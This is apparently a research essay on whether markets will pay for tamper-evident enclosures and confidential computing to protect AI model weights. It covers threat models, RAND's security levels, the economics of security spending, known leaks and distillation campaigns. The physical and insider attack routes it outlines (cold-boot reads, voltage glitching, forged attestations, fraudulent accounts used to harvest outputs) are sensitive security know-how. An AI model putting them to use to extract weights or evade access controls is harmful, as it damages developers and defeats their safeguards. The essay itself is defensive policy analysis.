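# Market incentives for tamper-evident hardware protecting AI model weights

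## What do tamper-evident hardware and confidential computing protect, and against whom?

Tamper-evident hardware is equipment on which physical interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find, such as a server with a numbered seal across its lid. Confidential computing runs a program inside an isolated area of a processor, so that even the machine's administrators cannot use software to read the program's data. Both can help guard an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but they protect against different thieves, so demand for one does not necessarily mean demand for the other. Chipmakers already sell confidential computing for AI chips, while tamper-evident enclosures for the same chips are mostly still proposals.

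Weights need protection because a thief who has them needs little else to abuse the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, listed two other requirements. The first is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second is the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Anyone without the weights has to assemble the training data, methods and enormous computing budget that produced them. Stealing weights means copying them, so the owner may not notice the theft and cannot take the copy back.

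Encryption protects model weights in storage, but they must normally be decrypted on the chip when the model runs, because the chip multiplies the user's input by their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout, but it is too immature for the scale and speed of AI, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

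### One model's path through a server

Suppose a developer (the weight owner) wants to run its model in a cloud company's datacenter (the cloud company is the hardware owner). The developer, the cloud company and the customers who send in their data would each like protection that does not depend on trusting the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design that works roughly as follows.

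The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with another key held in a key management system, a service that performs operations with keys without releasing them. The encrypted weights can then go into ordinary cloud storage. Outsiders who break into the storage get a file they cannot read. The remaining danger is that they keep the file and decrypt it years later, after somebody steals the key or breaks the cipher.

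To run the model, the host machine starts a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area on which confidential computing depends. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code loaded there and signs a statement, called an attestation, containing the fingerprint and a fresh public key. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If they match, it unlocks the data key, encrypts it under the fresh public key and sends it back. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt the data key, which it then uses to decrypt the weights.

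The weights still have to reach the AI accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does the model's multiplications. If the accelerator has no trusted execution environment (TEE) of its own, the weights cross the server's internal wiring unencrypted. If it has one, as NVIDIA's H100 does, the weights can cross encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them in its own memory. While the TEE is in use, the accelerator also turns off debugging tools and performance counters, which could leak the memory's contents.

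A dishonest administrator at the cloud company controls the operating system, the network and the storage. The design's threat model allows for this by assuming that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. He can copy the encrypted file, watch encrypted traffic and turn the machine off, but he cannot read the TEE's memory. He has better ways to get the weights than attacking the TEE directly. If the key management system belongs to the cloud company, anyone who can edit its access policy can grant themselves the right to decrypt. If he can access the computers on which engineers build the TEE's program, he can insert code that sends the weights out, and the developer may unknowingly approve the result. He can also exploit an old version of the program with a known flaw if it still has permission to receive keys. The weight owner can prevent these attacks, for example by running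 the key management system itself and by having each party rebuild the program from source and compare the results.

A technician who has opened the server is harder to defend against. He can chill the memory and read it after cutting the power (a "cold boot" attack), or read data from any wire that carries it unencrypted. He can disturb the chip's voltage at the instant it checks a signature, so that it accepts software it should refuse. Most seriously, he can try to extract the signing key, which he could use to forge attestations and make the key management system release the data key to an impostor. Petrie and Aarne (2025) noted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA did not then claim that its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on TEEs. Confidential computing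 is therefore strong against the outsider and fairly strong against the administrator, but its strength against the technician depends on the details of the chip and how long he can work undisturbed.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper protection is aimed at the technician. Engineers distinguish three properties, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly and cheaply notice that interference has happened, but does not prevent it. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference too expensive for some attackers, though not all. Tamper-responsive hardware (the paper's term is "tamper-respondent") detects interference and reacts, for instance by deleting its keys. A "secure enclosure" is any housing around a chip, server or whole rack that provides one or more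 of these properties.

Petrie and Aarne cite as evidence the monitoring of nuclear materials, which relies on seals and round-the-clock cameras. Datacenters typically have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but Petrie and Aarne argue that nobody could easily break the seals on a large fraction of a datacenter's accelerators without detection. This is a good argument if the worry is that a company or state will secretly repurpose thousands of chips, but it is much weaker for theft of weights, because a thief needs only the few machines that hold one complete copy.

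To resist tampering, a manufacturer can embed components in material that is difficult to cut or dissolve, so an attacker needs better tools and more time. Responding to tampering takes more engineering. A typical design runs a fine conductor back and forth through the enclosure walls and continuously measures its electrical resistance or capacitance. If a drill breaks the conductor, the reading changes and a circuit erases the keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the machine, and other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes.

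Another approach, which needs no battery, uses a physically unclonable function (PUF) to derive a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. If those variations are in the enclosure's wall, breaking the wall destroys the key, whether or not the power is on. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a design in which the same circuitry monitors for intrusion after it has produced the key.

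A thief needs to copy model weights only once, so a seal that is inspected after the theft can't prevent the loss. Petrie and Aarne argue that a device meant to keep confidential data from being stolen has to delete its data and keys when it detects tampering. They add that somebody also has to learn of the tampering, or the operator may put a compromised machine back to work. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

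Protection of this kind has existed for decades in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-protected devices that hold cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. The American standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Roughly, level 1 requires little physical protection, and level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings. Level 3 adds a stronger housing that erases secrets when someone opens a cover, and level 4 adds an envelope that detects penetration from any direction. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still thought that states could probably defeat the best enclosures then available. Meeting the standard does not assure protection against states, because its designers did not explicitly have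 them in mind as attackers, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

An HSM can guard the key that unlocks a model's weights, but it cannot run the model. Once the data key has gone to the TEE and the weights are in the accelerator's memory, the HSM's enclosure does not protect them. Protecting weights in use would require an enclosure around the accelerator, which is far larger than an HSM and gives off a great deal of heat.

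### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects to face. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and drew up a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes measures that should defeat that class, plus all the measures of the levels below.

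| Level | Attacker that the system should withstand | Some measures that concern hardware and physical access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers making untargeted attempts | The ordinary datacenters of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts | Guards, and entry only with authorization |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
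| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; no outside devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; routine, rigorous device inspections |

The scale does not cover insiders until SL3, so a company at SL2 has not claimed that it can stop its own administrator. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, and only "when available". RAND described it in mid-2024 as nascent and not ready for production, though RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize RAND's conditions: the encryption key must originate and stay inside the TEE, auditors must have checked the code, and the TEE must include protections against physical attack. The last condition is demanding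 for a commercial product, since NVIDIA was not claiming to meet it a year later.

Physical protection in RAND's security levels consists mostly of guards, logs and searches. The device inspections at SL5 come closest to a tamper-evidence requirement in RAND's summary of the levels, because inspectors can detect tampering only if it leaves signs. RAND also recommended developing devices like HSMs with an interface made for machine learning. It judged SL5 unattainable at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

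The upper end of the scale rests on judgments the experts disagreed about. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others believed no system could ever be much of a hurdle for the most capable states. The scale also does not specify which level a given model should have. A developer concerned only about criminals and its own disgruntled staff can aim for SL3, which, by RAND's list, requires neither confidential computing nor a tamper-evident enclosure.

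### What is on sale and what is on paper

Confidential computing has moved quickly since RAND wrote. Gekker and colleagues list NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium among the hardware that engineers can build on today. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's version in April 2025 was an early-access release that worked only within a single server, a serious limit when large models spread over many chips. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which VentureBeat called the first platform to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, with encryption on every connection between the chips. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, and its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* lists model weights among the things the technology protects while a program runs. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for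 agentic AI factories*, cloud providers adopting it include Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave and Lambda. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered NVIDIA's work on attesting the dozens of chips in such a rack as one system and extending attestation to new types of device.

Encrypting every link between chips also helps against the technician, because tapping a cable then gains him little and he has to attack the chips themselves. But link encryption leaves no evidence that someone opened the rack, and it doesn't erase anything when someone does.

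There are mainly proposals for that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design called flexHEG, whose main purpose is to let states and companies prove to one another how they are using their AI chips. Each chip would sit in a secure enclosure beside a "guarantee processor", which is small, open to outside audit, and able to see what goes in and out of the chip. A breach of the enclosure would wipe all secrets, including the private key that signs the chip's claims, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

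The enclosure could be larger than a chip, surrounding a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or, at the extreme, a building. Petrie and Aarne explain that larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they do not have to fit a particular accelerator so closely. But they also contain more parts that may fail and need repair, and a single breach exposes many chips at once. Early systems might have little physical security beyond locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Two obstacles to better protection are that no tamper-protection standard suits AI chips and that, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, nobody has extensively tested the existing techniques on chips this powerful.

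Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that is closer to the device RAND asked for. It would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant boundary. A TEE shares a general-purpose chip with many layers of other software, and a flaw in any of dozens of components can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers, only fixed hardware that accepts a short list of requests. Weights could be written to its memory once, and no request would read them out.

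Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take between 18 months and four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, in which a rival sends the model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The rival could copy much of the model's ability this way without access to its weights.

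### Who reads the evidence?

Unlike the other protections, tamper evidence is worthless until somebody inspects it. Who might pay for it depends heavily on who does the inspecting.

The simplest case is a hardware owner checking its own staff. An AI developer with its own datacenter can inspect its seals at any time, knows who was on shift, and can dismiss or prosecute the culprit. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, and open attackers, who don't care if they are caught. A technician who hopes to keep his job and his freedom is covert, and a seal may well deter him, but one who plans to flee the country after tampering with the hardware is an open attacker. The owner already has guards, cameras and entry logs, so seals add some protection, but perhaps not much.

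Tampering is harder for a weight owner to detect on someone else's machines. If a developer's model runs on a server in a customer's building, the customer can switch off the camera and open the rack in private, taking as long as it likes. The developer must either send an inspector or find a way to read the evidence remotely. Ordinary attestation covers only the device's identity and software, so a machine can pass while its case is open. A PUF enclosure would close this gap because a breach destroys the key that signs attestations. The machine could no longer produce a valid attestation, and the developer would see the failure remotely. Such an enclosure does more than a seal, since it responds to a breach by destroying its keys. A weight owner in this position has reason to want that response, with evidence as a by-product.

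An outside inspector, who might work for a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body, treats the hardware owner as the suspect and usually wants to know how the chips have been used. Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is enough for this purpose, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Tamper evidence alone therefore works best for the inspector, while the company that would buy the hardware may not want to be inspected.

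Petrie and colleagues write that demand for model security and American export controls could drive development of the components of their flexHEG design. Petrie and Aarne outline a research program of $10 million to $100 million for someone other than the chipmakers, and its first project is a tamper-evident enclosure ready for use within one to three years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because it "will likely be developed commercially to protect model weights", but they make no such prediction about tamper evidence. The difference makes sense if the buyer owns the weights, because such a buyer will pay to stop anyone from stealing a copy, and a broken seal shows only that someone may already have stolen one.

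## How much is protecting its weights worth to an AI developer?

A developer that considers only its own money should buy protection if the yearly cost is less than the reduction in the yearly probability of theft multiplied by the developer's loss from a theft. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, which may be far larger than the developer's own loss.

In an invented example, a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing. It believes that the theft of its best model would cost it $2 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Protected hardware would reduce that chance to 1% but add 2% to the computing bill, or $100 million a year. The developer declines because the hardware would reduce its expected losses by only $80 million a year (4% of $2 billion). It would break even if a theft cost it $2.5 billion.

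At this price, even a perfect product would only break even, because the developer's expected loss is $100 million a year. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of theft, which nobody has a good way to estimate. If the real chance were 20% and the hardware cut it to 4%, it would reduce the developer's expected loss by $320 million a year, and the developer should buy it.

The example also combines two kinds of protection. Suppose that four of the five points of risk come from intruders and administrators who use software, and one comes from people who can touch the machines. An enclosure that stopped every physical thief and nobody else would then be worth at most $20 million a year. Most of the value would come from stopping theft through software, which is the purpose of confidential computing. But a determined thief who can no longer get in through software has more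 reason to bribe a technician, so wide use of confidential computing might create some demand for enclosures.

### How much of an expected loss to spend

Security spending is often a matter of degree. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, worked out the best amount in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which became the standard model. Let *v* be the probability of a breach with no extra spending, *z* the amount spent, *S*(*z*, *v*) the probability that remains after spending it, and *L* the loss. (Gordon and Loeb fold the chance that anyone attacks at all into *L*.) The firm chooses *z* to maximize its net benefit:

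[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. For the two families of *S* that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

The number is easy to derive when the probability falls exponentially with spending, as in one of the two families. There, *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), where a larger *k* means that money buys more security. The best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL* is the loss that the first dollar prevents. If *x* is 1 or less, the first dollar does not pay for itself and the firm should spend nothing. If *x* is very large, a little money removes nearly all the risk, so the best share is small. The share peaks in between, at *x* = *e* (about 2.7), where it equals 1/*e*.

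In the invented example, 37% of the expected loss is $37 million, a little over a third of what the hardware costs.

The model assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, decides once how much to spend on security, and gets less protection from each dollar than from the one before. It also assumes that attackers do not react to the firm's defenses, which is a poor description of an intelligence agency. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses.

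Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% of the expected loss was a general limit on security spending, and it isn't. Jan Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case that met their conditions and justified spending up to 50%. By loosening the conditions slightly, he pushed the share close to 100%. If risk falls in a straight line to zero as spending rises, and eliminating it costs slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should pay to eliminate it. Kjell Hausken (2006) found that the limit can also fail when early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot. Yuliy Baryshnikov (2012) showed that the limit holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

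Hausken's case resembles a physical enclosure. Half an enclosure gives less than half the protection, because a thief can go in through the open side. A developer therefore faces a nearly all-or-nothing choice and may reasonably spend well over 37% of the expected loss. If a theft in the example cost $3 billion, the hardware would be worth $120 million, and the developer would be right to spend $100 million on it, which is two-thirds of the $150 million expected loss. The 37% limit is a better guide for protections that a developer can buy a little at a time, such as monitoring, audits, or confidential computing for a few selected models.

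### What the developer actually loses

The $2 billion is at least as doubtful as the 5%. A developer whose model is stolen loses the extra profit from being the only one to have it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Gekker and colleagues write of hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering for a frontier model. These figures are a poor estimate of the loss, because the developer has spent that money whether or not anyone steals the model, and it still has the model afterwards.

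That profit depends on how long the developer stays ahead. If being ahead earns it an extra $500 million a month, a theft that lets rivals catch up four months sooner costs it $2 billion. If they catch up five months sooner, the loss is $2.5 billion and the developer breaks even. The decision in this example therefore depends on a single month of lead, and on whether the thief can use the weights to compete.

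Selling a stolen model openly would be difficult in the United States or an allied country. Trade secret law allows the owner to sue and seek an injunction, and large companies would be reluctant to build on a service that a court might soon shut down. The owner may also recognize its model from the answers, particularly if it has planted a watermark. These obstacles shrink in a country whose courts will not cooperate, or if the thief publishes the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and competition pushes the price of its answers toward the cost of the electricity and chips. Publication is probably the worst outcome for the developer's revenue, although the thief earns nothing from it.

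A company could also serve a stolen model under its own brand. Something similar has already happened without any theft of weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had silently forwarded customers' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, and presented the responses as coming from its own Kimi model. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could detect this because the requests reached its own servers. A company running stolen weights on its own machines would send no requests to the developer's servers, and if it first trained the model a little further, the answers might not reveal the model's origin either.

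Security officials worry most about a government stealing a model and using it secretly. An intelligence agency could do a great deal of harm this way without the developer losing a sale, so the theft would hardly show in the developer's accounts.

An unreleased model has no sales to lose, so its theft mainly reduces the developer's lead over rivals. A rival would get the model's abilities before it could buy access to them, and could use them to develop its own next model. It would have few other ways to get them, because outsiders cannot query a model they have no access to. The Chinese campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026 all targeted its generally available models rather than Mythos, which it had not made generally available. Protecting weights is therefore likely to be worth most to the developer in the months before release. It may also be cheaper then, if the model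 runs on fewer machines than it will after release.

Finally, a theft that becomes known could drive away customers and investors. A broken seal helps the developer find the culprit and secure its remaining machines, but it is also an embarrassing discovery that the developer may have to disclose. A developer that cared only about its reputation might therefore prefer not to know about the tampering.

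### Leaks and thefts so far

Public records provide little basis for estimating either the probability that a model's weights will be leaked or stolen or the loss that would follow. In 2024 RAND counted one clear leak of a leading model's weights and one arguable one. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online in 2023 after Meta had given the weights to approved researchers. The arguable case was a model from the French developer Mistral, which appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee at a customer with early access had leaked it. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of a smaller company, NovelAI, and its image-generating models then circulated online.

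Nobody had to open a server in any of these cases, so a tamper-evident seal would have recorded nothing. The people behind the LLaMA and Mistral leaks already had access to the files, and NovelAI's intruders got in through software. Confidential computing might have helped Mistral by letting its customer use the model without holding a readable copy.

The leaks also provide little evidence of what the theft of a leading closed model would cost. Meta was not selling LLaMA and later gave away its successor. Mistral's chief executive described the company's leaked model as old.

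Several better-known cases concern code and trade secrets instead of weights. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its datacenters. The *New York Times* reported the same year that an intruder had read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. These cases show that people want AI companies' secrets and sometimes get them. They are weak evidence about hardware for protecting weights, because such hardware can't stop an engineer from memorizing an algorithm.

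No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public by late 2026. Such thefts may be rare, perhaps because the files are big and the machines well guarded, or thieves may have succeeded without anyone noticing. The record doesn't show which. RAND did not treat the lack of cases as reassuring. It listed ways to steal weights and looked for evidence that attackers had successfully used each one against real digital systems. Where it had no public evidence, it relied on experts who considered the attack likely or knew of real cases.

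A developer's finance department may be less persuaded. It can point to years of operation without a known loss, and the argument for spending $100 million rests on an analogy.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lowers the value of protecting weights because it gives a rival another way to get much of what it would gain by stealing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. The same month, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

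The campaigns then grew. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. It attributed over 151 million in the same period to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Alibaba's total was about nine times the February total for three companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six companies. The agencies described distillation as the core of those companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it had made development significantly faster and cheaper.

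If the hypothetical developer's rivals, who are four months behind, can close half the gap through distillation, stealing the weights gains them only two months. The loss from a theft then falls to $1 billion, and the hardware is worth $40 million a year. Distillation probably also lowers the chance of theft, since buying the model's answers through a false account is much easier and safer than breaking into a datacenter.

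The main reply is that distillation copies a model imperfectly. The copy is most reliable on the kinds of question the rival thought to ask, and the rival also needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April 2026 that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. But a model can appear to match on popular tests without matching on every task customers bring. A thief with the weights has the whole model, including abilities no outsider has tried. He can also query it as often as he likes, because the developer can't cut off his access, and so distill it far more thoroughly than a customer could.

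Developers can also make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards restrict access to the reasoning Claude produces before it answers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens extracted. The campaigns were so large that what remains after even a 90% cut may still matter. If that cut applied evenly to Alibaba's exchanges, it would leave about 15 million in three months, close to the number that alarmed Anthropic in February. Distillers also adapt. The three agencies describe tools that automatically switch routes when a developer blocks one, and others that check whether the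 developer has started to degrade its answers.

If defenses against distillation keep working, they will raise the value of protecting weights. A rival that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more to gain from stealing the model, and the developer has more to lose. Gekker and colleagues regard limits on distillation as a precondition for the full benefit of their proposed secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device for running a model. They suggest that the module return only the few most likely next tokens, withhold the model's reasoning, add random noise, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. A developer with a limited security budget would sensibly start with the software defenses, because distillation is happening every day and its weights may never be stolen.

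### A few months' lead

Stolen weights also lose value quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a competitor can match a stolen model's abilities six months later for less than a third of the original cost, and a year later for about a thirteenth. The thief also benefits from cheaper chips, but must still pay to run an older model and can't charge much for it once better and cheaper models are on sale.

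This is a good argument against paying a lot to protect an old model. It is weaker against protecting a developer's whole line of models, because the same hardware can protect next year's best model too. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach RAND's SL4 within two to three years through private investment, while SL5, the level for withstanding the most capable states, would take at least five. A five-year project makes sense only for protecting models that do not exist yet, because current ones will be obsolete before it finishes. Those future models may be worth much more.

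Besides serving customers with the stolen weights, a thief can continue training from them or use the model for AI research. Both uses are most valuable when the model is new, and they can help the thief keep up after the original has become obsolete.

Open-weight models further limit the loss. Anyone can download and run them, and the best are some months behind the best closed models. Researchers say that China's embrace of open weights is closing the capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer cannot lose more of a lead than it had. If a free model will match the stolen one in three months, then at $500 million a month a theft can cost at most $1.5 billion. The hardware in the example is then worth only $60 million a year.

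However, a short lead can still be very profitable. Developers spend billions of dollars to stay a few months ahead, which suggests they expect customers to pay for that lead. A smaller gap means fewer months of lead, but if better models can do far more valuable work, the value of each month could rise faster than the gap shrinks.

The gap between open and closed models also depends partly on distillation. Moonshot publishes weights for anyone to download, and the American agencies say that it extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If closed developers cut off such data, open models may fall further behind, and a stolen closed model would again put a thief more months ahead of them. Subtracting separate discounts for distillation and open-weight competition would therefore count some of the same effect twice, because part of that competition comes from distillation.

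These considerations make it harder to argue that a developer would lose much from the theft of a released model whose rivals are close behind. They matter much less for an unreleased model with a long lead, because nobody outside can distill it and no free substitute exists. A developer might reasonably pay a high price per chip to protect the few clusters that hold its newest work, even if it won't pay to protect all its chips.

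### What developers have asked for, and what they run

The leading developers have said publicly that they want confidential computing. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI asked for trusted computing to extend from the main processor to the AI accelerator, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip and only chips belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. According to Gekker and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, specifies confidential computing capabilities for the highest-risk models.

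In a joint paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a model owner could use confidential computing to run its model at a cloud company, on machines close to users for faster responses, or on a customer's premises, without sharing the model with whoever operates the machines. If the model has dangerous capabilities, they add, the owner may want the weights to stay confidential from the start of training, so that even its own staff cannot read them directly. This is more demanding than keeping out a cloud company's administrators, and it makes sense for a developer that worries about spies or disgruntled employees on its payroll.

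Requests for physical protection are rarer and vaguer. In the same 2024 document, OpenAI suggested research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a datacenter or wipe its data after suspected tampering, and into tamper-evident systems that could do the same. Systems that wipe data are usually called tamper-responsive. OpenAI did not offer to buy anything.

Deployment has lagged behind these statements. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to live services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's. They also write that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial. None of the three developers appears to have announced that it runs its main public service with the weights readable only inside TEEs.

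Google has gone further in public, but mostly to protect its users. Its Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models in a sealed environment on Google's own chips so that Google's staff cannot read what people send. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of users' data and of the model as independent goals that need separate designs. Customers in regulated industries often want assurance that the AI company cannot see their data, and Gekker and colleagues say that such assurance is becoming a competitive advantage. Purchases of confidential computing are therefore poor evidence that anyone is paying to protect weights. Google's sale of Gemini for customers' own datacenters is a clearer commercial case of protecting weights, because there confidential computing keeps the model from the customer.

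Developers also have cheaper ways than confidential computing to make theft harder. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, and its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits work because the weight files are so large, terabytes for frontier models according to RAND. Through a connection capped at one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. Because the limit costs little and already reduces the risk of theft, developers have less reason to buy confidential computing as well. However, the limit does not stop a technician from copying the weights inside the building and carrying them out on a drive.

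## Does running closed models on customers' own machines create demand?

A developer that keeps its model on machines it controls buys protection only to avoid a loss. When a customer wants to run the model on its own machines, the developer may refuse the sale unless something stops the customer from copying the weights, so protection can also bring in revenue.

Suppose a bank wants to run the hypothetical developer's model in its own datacenter, and the contract would earn the developer $10 million a year in profit. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone at the bank copies the weights, and a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year and the developer should refuse. If confidential computing cuts the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $4 million and the sale is worth $6 million a year, so the developer should be willing to pay up to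 that amount to protect its weights at this one bank. The bank may pay part of this because it wants the model.

Companies that sell the protection make the same argument. Fortanix, a security company that works with NVIDIA, tells model owners that its product will "Unlock New Revenue Streams". *How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft*, written for the company by Gururaj (2026), cites a Gartner survey in which 68% of organizations said that model owners were reluctant to put proprietary models in customers' environments. The figure is secondhand, and Fortanix has a commercial interest in citing it. It also counts customers who encountered reluctance, so it is weak evidence of how many sales the protection would enable or how much they would be worth.

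### Three parties that distrust one another

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties. The model owner fears that an administrator will copy its weights. The data owner fears that the model owner or the infrastructure operator will read the records it gives the model. The infrastructure operator fears that a program it runs for someone else contains malicious code. When a bank runs the model in its own datacenter, it is both data owner and operator, so the distrust is mainly between the bank and the model owner. If the bank hires another company to run its servers, all three parties are separate.

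The usual ways of supplying a model protect either the developer or the customer, but not both. According to NVIDIA, serving a model over the internet protects the developer's intellectual property, running open weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both.

The on-premises procedure resembles the one for a cloud datacenter, but the customer does some of the jobs. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the rest of the same reference design, it goes roughly as follows:

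1. The developer builds and signs a package containing the program that runs the model. It encrypts the weights, writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the key, and loads the key and the policy into a key management system on the customer's premises.
2. The customer's operator configures the server and starts the package inside a TEE. At this point the customer holds only an encrypted file.
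3. As in the cloud, the processor and the accelerator send attestations, and the key management system releases the key into the TEE only if they match the policy.
4. The customer sends in its data through its own network gateway, and decides where the answers go and what the logs keep. The developer sees neither the questions nor the answers.

NVIDIA calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". A contract could always forbid the bank to copy the weights, but the developer could not prevent it. Under this procedure, the bank never holds a readable copy outside the TEE.

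Each side still has to trust the other a little. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that the design does not protect against, including a malicious package from the developer, a compromised administrator of the key service, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) and physical attack. The bank can reduce the risk of a malicious package by controlling what leaves its network or by asking for an audit of the source code. The developer is in a harder position, because if the bank hosts and administers the key management system, the developer is relying on the people it set out not to trust. Fortanix keeps the key in an HSM from which it cannot be exported by ordinary means, and offers the HSM either on the customer's premises or as an online service. The online service keeps the key out of the bank's building, but a customer that wants its machines disconnected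 from the internet cannot use it.

### Announcements and installations

Google has the best-documented product. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that on 27 August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on an "air-gapped" version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in the customer's datacenter without an internet connection. A connected version was in preview. Google named five early customers: three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telecom company KDDI, and Liquid C2. According to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*, the three agencies would be among the first to run Gemini in their own datacenters. Google said the customers were excited about the product, but that is not much evidence of how heavily they use it.

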